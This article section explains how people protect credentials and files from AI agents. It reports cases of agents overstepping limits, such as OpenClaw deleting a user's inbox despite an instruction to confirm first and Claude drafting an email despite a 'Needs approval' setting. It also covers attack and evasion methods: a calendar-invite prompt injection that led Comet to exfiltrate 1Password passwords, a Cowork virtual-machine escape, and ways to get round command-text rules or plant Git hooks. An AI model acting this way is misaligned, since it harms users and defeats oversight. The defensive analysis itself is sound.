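
This weakens an argument that 1Password makes for its business products. In ITPro's *AI agents are creating new identity security risks*, two 1Password executives object to a program's authority being decided "once at login and then trusted all day". They want a check every time a program uses a credential. But an agent paying the electricity bill may use the credential only once, at login, and everything that can cost the user money happens afterwards. By the executives' reasoning, something should also check the payment.

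The website can't easily do that check, because it may have no way to tell the agent from the customer. UA.News' *1Password launches platform for AI agents to log in without password access* cites an Axios report that American banks have started to see agents acting in customers' accounts and often can't tell whether the customer asked them to. A broker doesn't solve this, because the bank still receives the customer's correct password.

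A better solution is a credential with fewer permissions. Some services let customers create restricted API keys, and in the Stony Brook experiment, nobody ran up charges on the restricted OpenAI and Anthropic keys. An electricity supplier could offer a login that lets the agent pay the current bill but not change the account. Until ordinary websites offer this, a user who lets an agent sign in usually lets it do everything the account allows.

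### The unlocked vault in Comet

A broker can keep passwords from an agent only if the agent can't operate the broker. In March 2026, security researchers at Zenity Labs published an attack on Comet, a browser with a built-in agent made by the AI company Perplexity. They had started studying the browser after Perplexity and 1Password announced a partnership in 2025.

The Decoder's *A calendar invite is all it took to hijack Perplexity's Comet browser* describes an attack that used a prompt injection in a calendar invitation. When the user asked Comet to deal with the invitation, the agent went to the website where 1Password customers view their vaults. By default, the 1Password extension stayed unlocked for up to eight hours and signed the user in to that site automatically, so the agent could open saved logins and send the passwords to the attacker. In a more serious version, the agent took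 over the 1Password account. Multi-factor authentication, which requires a code or device as well as the password, would have prevented the takeover but not the theft of individual passwords.

Neither program had malfunctioned. Comet did what its user could have done in the browser, and 1Password gave access to a vault the user had already unlocked. Hall and Sen (2026) defend the company on these grounds in *Security advisory for AI-assisted browsing interactions with the 1Password browser extension*, saying that the attack bypassed none of 1Password's security controls. That is true but little comfort to the user, because those controls depended on the owner being the only one using the unlocked browser.

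The same attack method let Comet read files on the user's computer. Perplexity responded with a block in the browser's code, which is on by default and doesn't depend on the model's judgment. The researchers found a way around it, and Perplexity released a second fix in February 2026.

The vault got weaker protection. 1Password added a setting to turn off automatic sign-in to its website and offered another that asks for confirmation before it fills in a password. Comet users can also block the agent from particular sites. When The Decoder reported on the attack, users had to turn on all three protections themselves. Hall and Sen also advise locking the extension while browsing untrusted content, which is inconvenient if the user wants the agent to sign in to sites.

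Agentic Mode came four months later and may close much of this gap. 1Password says the mode keeps the rest of the vault out of reach while a compatible agent controls the browser. But its technical description covers only what the extension shows on the page and doesn't mention automatic sign-in to the vault's website. Anyone who uses an agent in the same browser as 1Password should still turn automatic sign-in off.

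### Keys sent to the wrong address

The Docker Sandboxes flaw could make the proxy leak a key that the agent had never seen. Developers can add third-party "kits", which are packages that set up an agent and list the services it needs. When a developer first approved a kit, Docker recorded which web addresses could receive each key. On later runs, it checked only that the developer had approved the service, such as OpenAI, not where the key was going. If an update to the kit changed the address to an attacker's server, the proxy sent the real key there without prompting the developer.

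The Chinese technology site IT之家 adds in *请升级：Docker 沙箱曝泄密漏洞，影响 OpenAI、GitHub 等 AI 服务* that Docker's log recorded such a request only as an allowed connection, without showing that it carried a key. An administrator who read the log afterwards would have had no reason to suspect a theft.

Peyton Kennedy of the security company Endor Labs found the flaw, which affected 13 built-in services, including OpenAI, Anthropic and GitHub. Kennedy demonstrated it with a test key, and PCQuest reports no confirmation of widespread exploitation. Docker fixed it on 30 November 2026 in version 0.55.0, which sends a key only to the addresses the developer approved. If the record lists no approved address, Docker now treats the approval as missing. Users have to install the update, and anyone who ran an untrustworthy kit on an older version should also replace the keys.

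Docker's documentation had already described an approval prompt for when a kit requests a new address. The design was sound, but the code didn't implement it. The proxy became a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler, because it used the developer's authority at an address someone else had chosen. A broker has to check the destination every time it uses a secret, as 1Password does when it compares the page's address with the one saved in the login.

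### Software the broker has to trust

A broker sends a password to fewer places, but this makes the broker's own software a more valuable target. In November 2026, an attacker took over a 1Password employee's account on GitHub, where the company keeps its source code, and used it to put malicious code on 1Password's servers. Infosecurity Magazine's *1Password Hit by Backend Breach via Hijacked Employee GitHub Account* reports that the attacker copied names, email addresses and other account records. 1Password said the attacker did not reach vault contents, the keys that protect them, or its apps and browser extensions.

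For brokered logins, the apps and extensions matter most because they handle decrypted passwords. Malicious code in them could copy a password as the extension fills it in, however well the company has encrypted the vault. PCQuest's *1Password breach* makes the broader point that encryption depends on the integrity of the software that performs it. People who use a password manager take this risk even without an agent.

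1Password also has to trust the Claude app once the user has connected it. If an attacker compromised that app, it could send false requests, though the user would still have to approve each release.

A local agent with an unrestricted shell is a bigger problem because it can run code under the user's account. 1Password says that an attacker who can do that could interfere with its protections. The agent might read the browser's memory or change the software that fills in the password. With such an agent, the broker works only if something else limits the shell, or if the agent runs under a different account from the one that holds the vault.

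## The case for giving the agent a separate account or computer

A password manager can't reliably keep its secrets from an agent that can run any command under the same account. The user can run the agent somewhere that never held the secrets, such as a second account with an empty home folder or a rented machine in a data centre, instead of guarding each secret where it is.

In *I don't want AI agents controlling my laptop*, the software engineer Sophie Alpert (2025) argues that it is too hard to wall off parts of one user's desktop from an agent. Desktop systems have some protections between programs, such as requiring permission to record the screen, but an agent that operates the computer needs most of those permissions anyway. She writes that separate user accounts do form a real boundary, but in practice people do all their work under one account, so there is no good way to give an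 agent access to everything except the password manager, the bank, the `.aws/credentials` file and the API keys in environment variables.

Her four exceptions would each need a different control, because the password manager is an application, the bank is a website in a browser tab, the credentials file is ordinary text, and environment variables pass automatically to programs started from the same terminal. The user would also have to remember all four. In a new account, the user chooses what to add instead of what to remove, so the agent can't open a file the user forgot about. This is the fail-safe default that Saltzer and Schroeder recommended in 1975.

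Alpert also sees promise in the browser, which already prevents websites from reading each other's cookies. A browser maker could let users choose which sites an agent may use and have the browser enforce that choice. This could keep the agent off the bank's website, but it wouldn't stop the agent from reading the credentials file.

### Four places to run an agent

The cheapest option is a second account on the same computer. Code of Honor's *sandvault*, an open-source tool for programmers, creates a macOS account for the agent and adds Apple's sandbox. The agent can't open the user's home directory, browser profile or mounted drives. Blocking mounted drives matters because macOS can give every account access to an external drive, so the agent's account might be able to read an encrypted drive once the user unlocks it.

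Sandvault's author looked at containers and full virtual machines first, but wanted something with less overhead that would make it safe to run agents with approvals switched off. The claim on the project page that sandvault "eliminates" the risk to the user's files and logins is too strong, because both accounts share one copy of macOS. A flaw that gave the agent administrator rights would expose the main account too.

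A virtual machine has its own kernel, the core of an operating system. An agent that takes over that kernel still has to get past the software that runs the virtual machine, unless that software already shares too much with the real computer. Anthropic's guide to isolating Claude Code rates a dedicated virtual machine as the strongest separation it covers. Cowork used to run in a virtual machine on the user's own computer. In July 2026, The Hacker News reported a flaw that let the agent leave that virtual machine and read and write files across the Mac. Anthropic closed the researchers' report as informative without issuing a fix, though newer versions of Cowork run in the cloud by default.

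A spare computer has its own disk and its own copy of everything. Microsoft is trying to make this option easier for people who don't use a terminal. JC's *Microsoft transforma o Windows em plataforma para inteligência híbrida* (2026) describes new tools for setting up mini-PCs that only run agents. But the spare is usually on the same home network as the main computer and may be able to open shared drives there. Its owner can also quickly undo the separation by signing in to the same browser profile with syncing on, which may copy every saved password to the spare.

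Running the agent on a cloud machine keeps it off the user's home network. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely*, each Cowork session now gets a temporary environment on Anthropic's servers, which can't reach the user's home or company network and is deleted when the session ends. The exceptions are tasks that Pro, Max and Ultra subscribers started on their own computers before 6 October 2026, which still run there. Microsoft sells companies a similar service, Windows 365 for Agents, which gives the agent a disposable cloud PC.

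| Where the agent runs | What it shares with the main account | What a misled agent can reach | What an escape exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second user account | The operating system, applications installed for everyone, folders open to all users | Its own files and anything the user has shared | The main account and any storage unlocked in it |
| Virtual machine on the same computer | The hardware and any shared folders | The same | The main account |
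| Spare computer | The home network and any online account signed in on both | Everything on the spare | Other devices on the network |
| Cloud machine | Only what the user connects | The connected files and accounts | The provider's systems, possibly including other customers' data |

For everyday use, the third column matters more than the fourth, because a line planted in a PDF is enough to mislead an agent, whereas an escape requires a flaw or a bad setting. Most users will never experience an escape. The user decides what goes into the third column.

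### Muse and the check on what leaves

Muse, the personal assistant that Meta launched in the United States in September 2026, asks for access to the user's email, calendar, finances, health apps and smart home in order to be useful. People message it from a phone, a browser or WhatsApp. SecurityWeek's *Meta Launches Personal AI Agent, Muse, Emphasizes Safety and Privacy* explains that it runs in a virtual machine in Meta's cloud, which holds both the agent and the user's data.

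Meta therefore gives the agent access to the data but not the credentials. SiliconANGLE's *Meta debuts its ‘secure by design’ personal AI agent Muse* (2026) quotes Meta vice president Tarek Sheasha on the design. The harness runs in an isolated compartment without real credentials, and all its contact with the outside world passes through a separate checking process called Sentinel, which the agent "can't override". Sentinel checks whatever is about to leave the virtual machine against existing policies. The action goes ahead if a policy allows it; otherwise, Muse's user gets a notification and has to approve it. For purchases, the payment company Stripe issues a card number that works only once, so it is useless to anyone who steals it afterwards.

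Isolation limits where the agent runs, and checking what the agent sends can catch some of what isolation misses. Narrower policies stop more. For example, if a user gets tired of approving every email and lets Muse send them freely, a planted instruction could make Muse email the user's bank statements to a stranger. The policy would allow this unless it also limited the recipients.

### Agent accounts in Windows

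Alpert acknowledged that a major redesign of the operating system might change her view, and guessed that Apple and Microsoft could be working on one. A month later, Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025) announced separate accounts for agents. Each agent would have a standard account, without administrator rights, and a workspace with its own desktop. Microsoft said it would defend the workspace as a security boundary, which means treating a way out of it as a flaw to fix. The feature was off by default, and only an administrator could turn it on, which enabled it for everyone who used the computer.

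Windows Latest (2025) expected this design to keep agents out of credential stores and the folders where applications keep their data. That would protect the password manager, the hardest item on Alpert's list. But according to Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025), an agent could still request read and write access to Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos. From December 2025, Windows required the user's consent first, and the user could set each agent's access to always, ask or never. The setting covers the six folders as a group, so an agent that needs Downloads gets Documents too. Many people keep tax returns and recovery codes for their online accounts in those two folders. Agents could also open any folder accessible to all users of the computer and any application installed for all users.

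Microsoft has since built a broader system, Microsoft Execution Containers, which became generally available on 7 October 2026. A developer or a company's administrator lists the files and network addresses that an agent needs, and Windows blocks everything else. Microsoft's announcement, *Microsoft Execution Containers*, gives the example of an agent that updates a website. The agent can change the site's code and read the server's configuration, but Windows stops it from changing the configuration, even if that looks like the quickest way to finish.

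One type of container, the session container, still gives the agent a separate account. Clubic's *Microsoft veut empêcher les agents IA de faire n'importe quoi* describes it as having its own Windows account, desktop and clipboard, so an agent can work in applications for hours without touching the user's session. Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) says that this separation protects the user from fake windows and from keystrokes that the agent sends to the wrong program. Windows also records the agent's activity under the agent's own identity, so anyone investigating a deleted file can see whether the user or the agent deleted it.

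An agent that supports Execution Containers doesn't necessarily get its own account. The lighter process container is a sandbox that works within the user's environment and limits what the code inside it can open. GitHub's command-line coding agent uses this type. Microsoft's *Build and run agents locally on Windows* recommends a pattern for coding agents in which only tool calls and the code they run go into containers. JC lists OpenAI's Codex among the products that already support the system and says that Anthropic's tools and Muse will follow. A user who wants a separate account has to find out which container each product uses.

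The system is also new. Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft Recasts Windows as a Platform* (2026) noted in June that the preview code came with a warning not to treat any of its profiles as a security boundary. General availability means Microsoft considers the containers ready for customers, which is a weaker assurance than its 2025 promise about the agent workspace. The type with the strongest separation, a very small virtual machine, was still experimental in October.

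### How convenience brings the access back

An agent in an empty account can't do much for its owner, so the owner starts giving it access to more. As Anthropic's guide to Cowork says, "Isolation limits where Claude's code runs. It doesn't limit what Claude reads or does."

Suppose a user wants Cowork to file the month's invoices and pay the electricity bill. The session begins on Anthropic's servers with none of the user's files. The invoices are in the Downloads folder, so the user connects that folder through Claude's desktop app, and Claude can now read, change and delete its contents. Some invoices arrived by email, so the user connects Gmail. The electricity supplier's website requires a login, so the user lets Claude work in Chrome, where the user is already signed in to that site and a dozen others. The accounting program has no connector and no website, so the user turns on screen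 control.

Each of these decisions is reasonable, and together they give Claude much of the access it would have had as an ordinary program on the laptop. Screen control restores the most access because it acts on the real desktop, outside the isolated environment. Anthropic warns that screen control isn't limited to the folders the user has connected. Through an approved application, Claude can open, change or delete files anywhere that application can. Cowork normally asks before permanently deleting a file, but this protection doesn't apply to screen control.

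Some features restore part of the agent's access in less visible ways. Cowork's network rules restrict which addresses its environment may contact, but they don't apply to Claude's web search or the Chrome extension. Add-ons can include small server programs that run on the user's computer with the same permissions as any other program there.

According to Anthropic, a prompt injection can succeed only if Claude reads something from outside the user's trusted sources and can take an action that hurts the user. Moving the agent to another machine removes neither condition. For example, a cloud session with Gmail connected reads mail from strangers and may be able to send mail as the user.

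If an agent can write to a folder that the main account also uses, it can change a script there, and the user may later run that script with full permissions. Anthropic warns that in its own product, Claude Code, a confined session that can edit the configuration files could add commands that run outside the sandbox the next time the user starts the program. Anthropic's sandboxing tool blocks the riskiest of these changes by default, and the guide tells users to deny writes to the remaining configuration paths and to review writable folders after the agent has worked unattended.

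Sandvault can copy a programmer's code project into the agent's account. The agent's changes come back only when the programmer fetches them, so the programmer can read them first. Anyone can do something similar with invoices by copying the eleven PDFs into a dedicated folder, as Anthropic suggests, and giving the agent access to that folder instead of all of Downloads. People stop doing this because it takes a few minutes each time.

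### What separation costs

The main drawback of a separate account is that the agent has only the context someone thought to provide. In the user's own account, it could look at last year's folders to see how the user names them, or search old mail to check whether an invoice is a duplicate. Clubic notes that an agent may get stuck because it lacks one file or service it turns out to need. The user then has to work out what is missing, and the quickest fix is to share more than necessary.

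Someone also has to set up the agent's account with its own applications, settings and logins. Developers who test iPhone apps need Apple's Simulator, so sandvault includes a special bridge to it. Virtual machines take up memory and disk space too, and even the very small ones that Microsoft is testing need more resources and management than lighter containers, according to IlSoftware.it's *Windows 11 mette gli agenti AI in sandbox*. In early versions of the Windows agent workspace, the computer wouldn't go to sleep while the agent had an open conversation, and a user who tried to shut it down could get a warning that somebody else was still using the PC.

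Separation causes the least trouble for programmers. A code project sits in its own folder, with a list of the software it needs, and rarely depends on the programmer's private mail. Alpert expected most coding agents to move to cloud machines, which also let a team work in identical environments and run several agents at once. She suggested that companies give agents their own credentials, with fewer permissions than the employee who starts them. Most household accounts don't offer such a limited login, and a personal assistant has to work with the same mail, calendar and money that separation is meant to keep out of its reach.

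Cloud machines also reduce privacy. When Claude opens a local file from a cloud session, Anthropic processes the file on its own servers. Meta keeps the user's data in the same virtual machine as Muse. Its policies forbid staff to look inside, but David Singleton, a Meta vice president, told Wired that the company technically could. Meta plans a later version that SiliconANGLE says will run in protected hardware with keys that the user holds, so that Meta could not look inside.

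Even when the agent runs on the user's own computer, the files Claude reads go to the company that runs the model. A virtual machine or a spare computer therefore keeps private only the files that the agent never opens. To keep the other files private, the user has to run the model locally too. Microsoft's October announcement included support for several models that run on the PC itself.

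## The case for broad access under the user's approval

An agent running in the user's account has context that a separate account lacks, such as last year's folders and old mail. Some developers and users therefore want the agent to have nearly all of the user's access, with the user approving risky steps. They argue that the computer's owner should decide what runs on it and what it may open, that an assistant is more useful the more it can reach, and that fixed bans block legitimate work.

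OpenClaw is the best-known agent built on this view. Goldman (2026) wrote in Fortune that it had shown "just how reckless AI agents can get" while attracting a devoted following.

### OpenClaw

Peter Steinberger released the AI agent OpenClaw in November 2025. Users send it requests through a chat app such as WhatsApp, and it answers email, manages a calendar or checks in for a flight. Scientific American's *OpenClaw* quotes Federico Viticci, founder of MacStories, who called running the agent on his Mac mini "the most fun and productive experience I've had with AI in a while". When OpenClaw can't do something, giving it better tools often solves the problem.

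Steinberger wants an "unshackled" assistant, according to algieg's notes on his views in *OpenClaw (formerly Molt/Cloud) Overview*. He predicts that 80% of specialized apps, such as fitness trackers and to-do lists, will disappear once one assistant can do their work. Even critics accept that access makes such an agent useful. A Krebs on Security article is mostly about the dangers, but it describes OpenClaw as most useful "when it has complete access to your digital life".

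By default, OpenClaw doesn't ask before it runs a command on its owner's computer. OpenClaw's May 2026 documentation calls this "intentional UX [user experience], not a vulnerability by itself". The owner can change two settings, described in langcraft-flux's *Security & Permissions*. One can block all commands, allow only those on a list, or allow everything. The other determines whether OpenClaw asks never, only about commands that aren't on the list, or always. An owner who leaves both alone has in effect approved everything by installing the program. Padmanabhan (2026), in *Your assistant, your machine, your risk*, notes that Steinberger's documentation is explicit that running an agent so close to the operating system has serious implications.

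This default makes sense if the main danger is a stranger giving the agent orders. According to OpenClaw's *Security*, most chat apps answer an unknown sender with a pairing code, and the agent never processes the message. But the code doesn't stop prompt injection in email the owner asks the agent to read.

Telling the agent to ask first isn't enough either. An approval rule protects the user only if the software running the agent holds the action until somebody approves it. Summer Yue, director of safety and alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, had told the agent OpenClaw to "confirm before acting", but in February 2026 it began deleting the messages in her inbox anyway. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to her Mac mini.

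### Work that bans prevent

Every ban on an agent stops some work that the owner has a right to do:

- An agent that can't open the password manager can't find the thirty accounts that still share one old password and change them.
- An agent that can't touch encrypted storage can't recover family photographs from an encrypted backup after the main disk fails.
- An agent that can't edit other programs' settings files can't repair the one that makes a mail program crash.
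- A ban on terminals and system settings gets in the way of finding out why the printer has stopped working.
- A ban on approving security prompts stops an agent from setting up a screen reader for someone who can't see the prompts.
- A ban on trading applications stops it from collecting the year's trades for a tax return.

Most of these jobs are rare enough to do by hand, but people want help with the jobs they find tedious or don't know how to do. The password ban may even leave the owner less safe, because thirty accounts keep a password that a thief may already have.

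Mac users have complained about a protection in macOS 27 that they can't find a way to switch off. *Golden Gate Application Support Protection* quotes a user who found that Terminal could no longer open the folder where Firefox keeps its data, but could still open the folder of MacPass, a password manager. The user traced the difference to Apple's built-in list of applications. Commenters objected that Firefox's folder contains settings files for people to edit and backups to restore by hand. One accepted that the protection could help "a naive user" but wanted a way to opt out.

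Firefox's folder also holds cookies and saved passwords, which is a good reason to keep an agent out. But the rule applies to Terminal no matter who types the command, so it blocks the owner too. A permission prompt would let the owner in, but it would also let the agent in if the owner approved it without reading.

### What one approval covers

Products differ in how much the user agrees to with a single decision.

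| Type of approval | What one decision covers | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per action | One command, message or edit | Claude Code with manual approval | The user sees a great many prompts |
| Per application | Everything the agent does in that program | Codex's control of the screen | The user approves harmful uses along with harmless ones |
| Per session | A folder or login for the length of a task | 1Password's approval of a login for Claude | The task may change after the user agrees |
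| "Always allow" | All later requests of the same kind | "Don't ask again" in Claude Code | The user may forget the rule exists |
| Second model | Whatever the reviewing model accepts | Claude Code's auto mode | The user doesn't see most decisions |

macOS uses per-application approval too, for example with Full Disk Access, which lets a program read most protected files.

Permission settings don't always do what their names suggest. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026. In Anthropic's Claude chatbot, users could set a tool to "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked". With "Needs approval" selected, Claude still created an email draft without asking, and explained afterwards that it had inferred permission from the request. In Cowork, the researchers found no way within the app to take back access to a folder.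 A new session started without that access, but a reopened old session still had it.

ChatGPT's chat mode asked about every action covered by a permission setting, and the researchers found no way to approve anything in advance. Its agent mode, which worked in a remote browser, had no permission settings and opened Gmail freely. The owner's right to decide supports broad access only if products let the owner make that decision and later withdraw approval.

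Having a second model review actions removes most approval prompts. In Claude Code's auto mode, Claude can read files, and edit those in the current project, without review. A separate model approves or blocks most other actions, including shell commands. According to Anthropic, this reviewer receives the user's messages and Claude's tool calls, but not Claude's explanations or the contents of the files it has read, so Claude can't persuade it to approve an action, and text planted in a file doesn't reach it directly. A quick first check errs towards blocking, and a slower second check reasons about whatever the first one flagged. If the reviewer blocks an action, Claude receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

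Anthropic made auto mode the default for most Claude Code subscribers in August 2026 and announced in October that most Claude apps would follow. Auto mode is a system for approving actions, but Anthropic designed its reviewer never to approve sending the user's code or secrets to an outside address. Users who want to do that have to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

### How people answer permission prompts

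Most of the requests that Claude Code users see are harmless, and a careful user would approve those, so the 97% approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. A better test of their care is to insert a harmful request and see who refuses it.

Anthropic ran such a test with 1,053 paid professional testers, who believed they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, which would not actually run. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Only 143, or 13.6%, refused the command. About 17% of testers who saw it early in a session refused, compared with about 5% of those who saw it after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

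Anthropic published these results to justify its new default, and the testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have read less closely than people whose own files were at risk. But the decline over a session fits what programmers report about themselves. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 47.7% believed they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them, and 20.6% approved by default. A third had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained of having to click something "every 10 seconds".

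In the survey, 61.7% of the same people said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data, and 56.1% said they would never grant it administrator rights. But people can't keep to these limits if they approve requests without reading them.

Many users turn off some or all permission prompts. Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code users had at some point either switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules allowed any script in a language such as Python, which is almost the same as allowing every command.

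Experience changes how people supervise an agent. New Claude Code users let all actions run automatically in about 20% of sessions, The Decoder reported from an Anthropic study of February 2026. After 750 sessions, the share was over 40%, according to a summary by jc-aiwiki. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, at a rate of about 9%, compared with 5% for beginners. This may be a sensible shift from approving every step to watching and stepping in when something looks wrong. But this approach works only when somebody is watching and the action takes long enough to stop, and Yue lost messages even though she was watching, because they were deleted while she ran to her computer.

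Even a very low error rate adds up over many requests. Suppose a user has a 1% chance of wrongly approving each harmful request and receives 100 of them, each independent of the others. The chance of refusing all 100 is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one wrong approval is about 63%.

The measured rates are far worse than 1%. Anthropic's testers approved 86.4% of the dangerous commands, so a single harmful request would usually get approved. At auto mode's miss rate of 11%, the chance of at least one wrong approval passes 50% at the sixth harmful request. Real requests aren't independent, because a tired user may make several mistakes in a row and an attacker can repeat whatever worked. Harmful requests are rare in ordinary use, so most people can click through prompts for months without losing anything.

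### Would fewer and better prompts help?

People do stop and think about some requests. When Claude presents a plan, users reject it 39% of the time, compared with 3% for individual permissions. Some users who reject a plan may just want the work done differently, but plans also appear less often than permission prompts and describe the work in terms the user can judge.

A prompt to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine but doesn't show what the script will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that failures of user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had let actions run without prompts, and in 31 the prompt didn't show what the command would do to the files. Some cases involved both.

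People who favour approval can reply that these are faults in the prompts, and that fewer and better ones would fix them. A sandbox removes many prompts by letting the agent work freely within set limits and ask only when it needs to go beyond them. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports that this cut the number of prompts by 84% in the company's own use. A reviewing model can remove others. Cursor reports that only about 7% of chats with its automatic reviewer interrupt the user at all. For the prompts that remain, Salerno and colleagues recommend showing whether the user can undo the action and letting users reject a whole approach, so that the agent doesn't propose another version of it.

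An experiment with people outside the software industry gives some reason for doubt. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 participants supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and purchases. The tasks required 11 of the assistant's 18 actions. The other seven went beyond the tasks, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. The prompts stated the amount, recipient or data involved in plain language.

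Participants who had to decide on all 18 actions approved 40% of the seven unnecessary ones. Others saw only ten prompts, because a model had already allowed the safest actions, but they were no more careful and approved 46%. Another group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 81% of their rules, then approved two-thirds of the unnecessary actions the assistant asked about.

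Nobody's real money or messages were at risk, and Yan assigned later recruits only to the group that set rules, so assignment wasn't fully random. Participants may also have welcomed some of the extra actions. Among participants who decided on every action, 88% approved calling the airport to confirm the flight, but only 21% approved posting publicly that the user was travelling. Still, 35% let the assistant read private messages that it didn't need. Clear wording helps people see what they are approving, but it doesn't make them check whether the task requires it.

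The reviewing model also makes mistakes. In an earlier test by Anthropic, auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions, but it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer had detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as approved by the user. For example, it could treat a request to clean up a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic advises against using auto mode in place of careful human review on high-stakes systems.

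Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes an outside test on harder cases, 128 scenarios in which it was unclear how much the user had authorized. Auto mode let through 81% of the actions it should have stopped. Many of these were edits to project files, which the reviewer never checks. The 81% rate is a poor guide to everyday use because the researchers deliberately chose ambiguous requests, but people often give ambiguous instructions.

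Approval is most useful for requests that are rare, serious and easy to understand, such as paying an $84 bill or permanently deleting a named folder. A user can reasonably expect to read two or three such requests a day. The agent's hundreds of smaller actions must run without a prompt, and a sandbox can make that safe only if the operating system enforces its limits.

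## How the operating system blocks files and network connections

A sandbox restricts an agent through the operating system's kernel. Programs must send the kernel a request each time they open a file or a network connection, and the kernel blocks requests that the sandbox doesn't allow, whatever the agent's reason for making them. Unlike permission prompts and rules in the agent's instructions, this doesn't depend on somebody reading a prompt or the model following a rule.

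An operating system can enforce a ban on files or network connections without the agent's cooperation, at least for the commands the agent runs. The user's protection depends on what developers put on the forbidden list, which often leaves out stored keys, and on how much of the agent runs inside the sandbox.

### Rules about commands and rules about files

Suppose a user wants to keep an agent from reading the Amazon keys in `~/.aws/credentials`. The harness could reject `cat ~/.aws/credentials`, which prints the file, but the agent could still print it with `head`, copy it and print the copy, or open it with a short Python script. The script could assemble the path from pieces, so that the file's name never appeared in the command. The harness would need a rule for every way of writing the command. All of these commands have to open the same file through the operating system, so a single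 operating system rule that blocks the file covers them.

According to Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, the harness checks a command's text before the command runs, whereas the operating system limits the running process, even if the command "does more than its name suggests".

Rules that match a command's wording can also let it run outside the sandbox, which is safe only if the program it names is safe. Claude Code users can list such exceptions for tools that don't work inside the sandbox. If the list includes a script in the project folder, the agent can rewrite the script and then run it with the user's full access. OpenAI has similar rules that let common, harmless commands run outside Codex's sandbox without approval.

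### Seatbelt on macOS

Seatbelt is the framework built into macOS for restricting a process. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI Sandbox Internals*, describes how Codex uses it. Codex writes a profile, which is a list of rules, and passes it to Apple's `sandbox-exec` program, which starts the command under those rules. A simplified profile for an agent that may read everything but write only to an invoices folder would look like this:

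```
(version 1)
(deny default)
(allow file-read*)
(allow file-write* (subpath "/Users/ana/Invoices"))
```

The second line blocks anything that no other line allows, so network connections fail under this profile. Real profiles are much longer because ordinary programs also need many of the system's background services. Zed is a code editor with its own agent. Its documentation, *Sandboxing*, describes a list of permitted services that excludes the clipboard, audio capture and the services that could start a program outside the sandbox.

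Seatbelt checks its rules at each request, so a rule can cover a file that doesn't exist yet. Apple's manual has long marked `sandbox-exec` as deprecated, meaning that Apple advises developers not to rely on it, but Codex and Zed still use it.

### Bubblewrap, Landlock and seccomp on Linux

On Linux, all three products use bubblewrap, an open-source tool that gives a command its own view of the computer. It relies on namespaces, a kernel feature that can give different processes different versions of the same resource. In Vaughan's example, Codex runs `bwrap --ro-bind / / --bind $CWD $CWD`. The first part lets the command read the whole disk but not write to it, and the second makes the current folder writable. Bubblewrap can also start from an empty disk and add only the folders a command needs.

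Namespaces can also isolate a program from the network. Claude Code runs each sandboxed command in a network namespace that has no connection to the real network. The command can connect only through a proxy outside the sandbox, which checks the name of each site the command tries to reach.

Landlock and seccomp are kernel features that restrict a process without changing its view of the system. Landlock gives a process a list of folders it may read or write, and the kernel denies access to all others. Seccomp filters system calls, the requests that programs make to the kernel. It can block the call that opens a network connection, but it can't read the file name in a request, so it can't protect a particular file.

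In November 2025, Codex used Landlock to restrict file access and seccomp to restrict network access, according to *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis* (Willison, 2025). By June 2026, the default was bubblewrap and seccomp, with Landlock as a fallback, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. One likely reason is that a Landlock list can only grant access. It can't grant access to a project folder and then withhold access to a folder inside it, whereas bubblewrap can place a read-only version of the inner folder over the original.

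Bubblewrap sets up the command's view of the filesystem before the command starts, so it can miss protected paths created later. Zed warns that an agent with write access to a folder called `/foo` could create `/foo/.git`, which the sandbox would have protected had it existed at the start. Git can run programs named in that folder's settings, so the agent could plant one that runs when the user later uses Git. Anthropic describes the same limitation in the Linux version of its sandbox runtime, a separate package that can confine a whole program. On Linux, the runtime lists protected paths once at launch and misses any that the session creates afterwards. On macOS, it checks protected paths at each write.

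Codex lets a user block it from reading any file in the project whose name ends in `.env`. On Linux and Windows, it may have to find the matching files before the sandbox starts, and OpenAI's *Permissions* tells users to set how many folders deep it should look. A matching file below that depth presumably stays readable.

The sandbox also has to ensure that a permission applies only to the file or folder the user approved. An agent that can write in `/foo` could replace `/foo/bar` with a link to a secret folder. Permission to write in `/foo/bar` would then let it write in the secret folder. On Linux, Zed prevents this by opening the approved path first and tying the permission to the actual file or folder it finds there. Zed can't guarantee this protection for files on a Windows drive accessed through WSL, the Linux environment inside Windows, although its developers couldn't exploit the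 gap in their own tests.

### OpenAI's design for Windows

Windows had no ready equivalent of Seatbelt or bubblewrap when OpenAI brought Codex to it. Users had to approve nearly every command or give Codex full access, according to Wiesen, in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*. Wiesen, an engineer at OpenAI, looked at three Windows features and rejected all of them:

- AppContainer, the native Windows sandbox, suits an app whose developer knows in advance what it needs to open. Codex runs Git, Python and whatever else a job calls for, so nobody can write that list.
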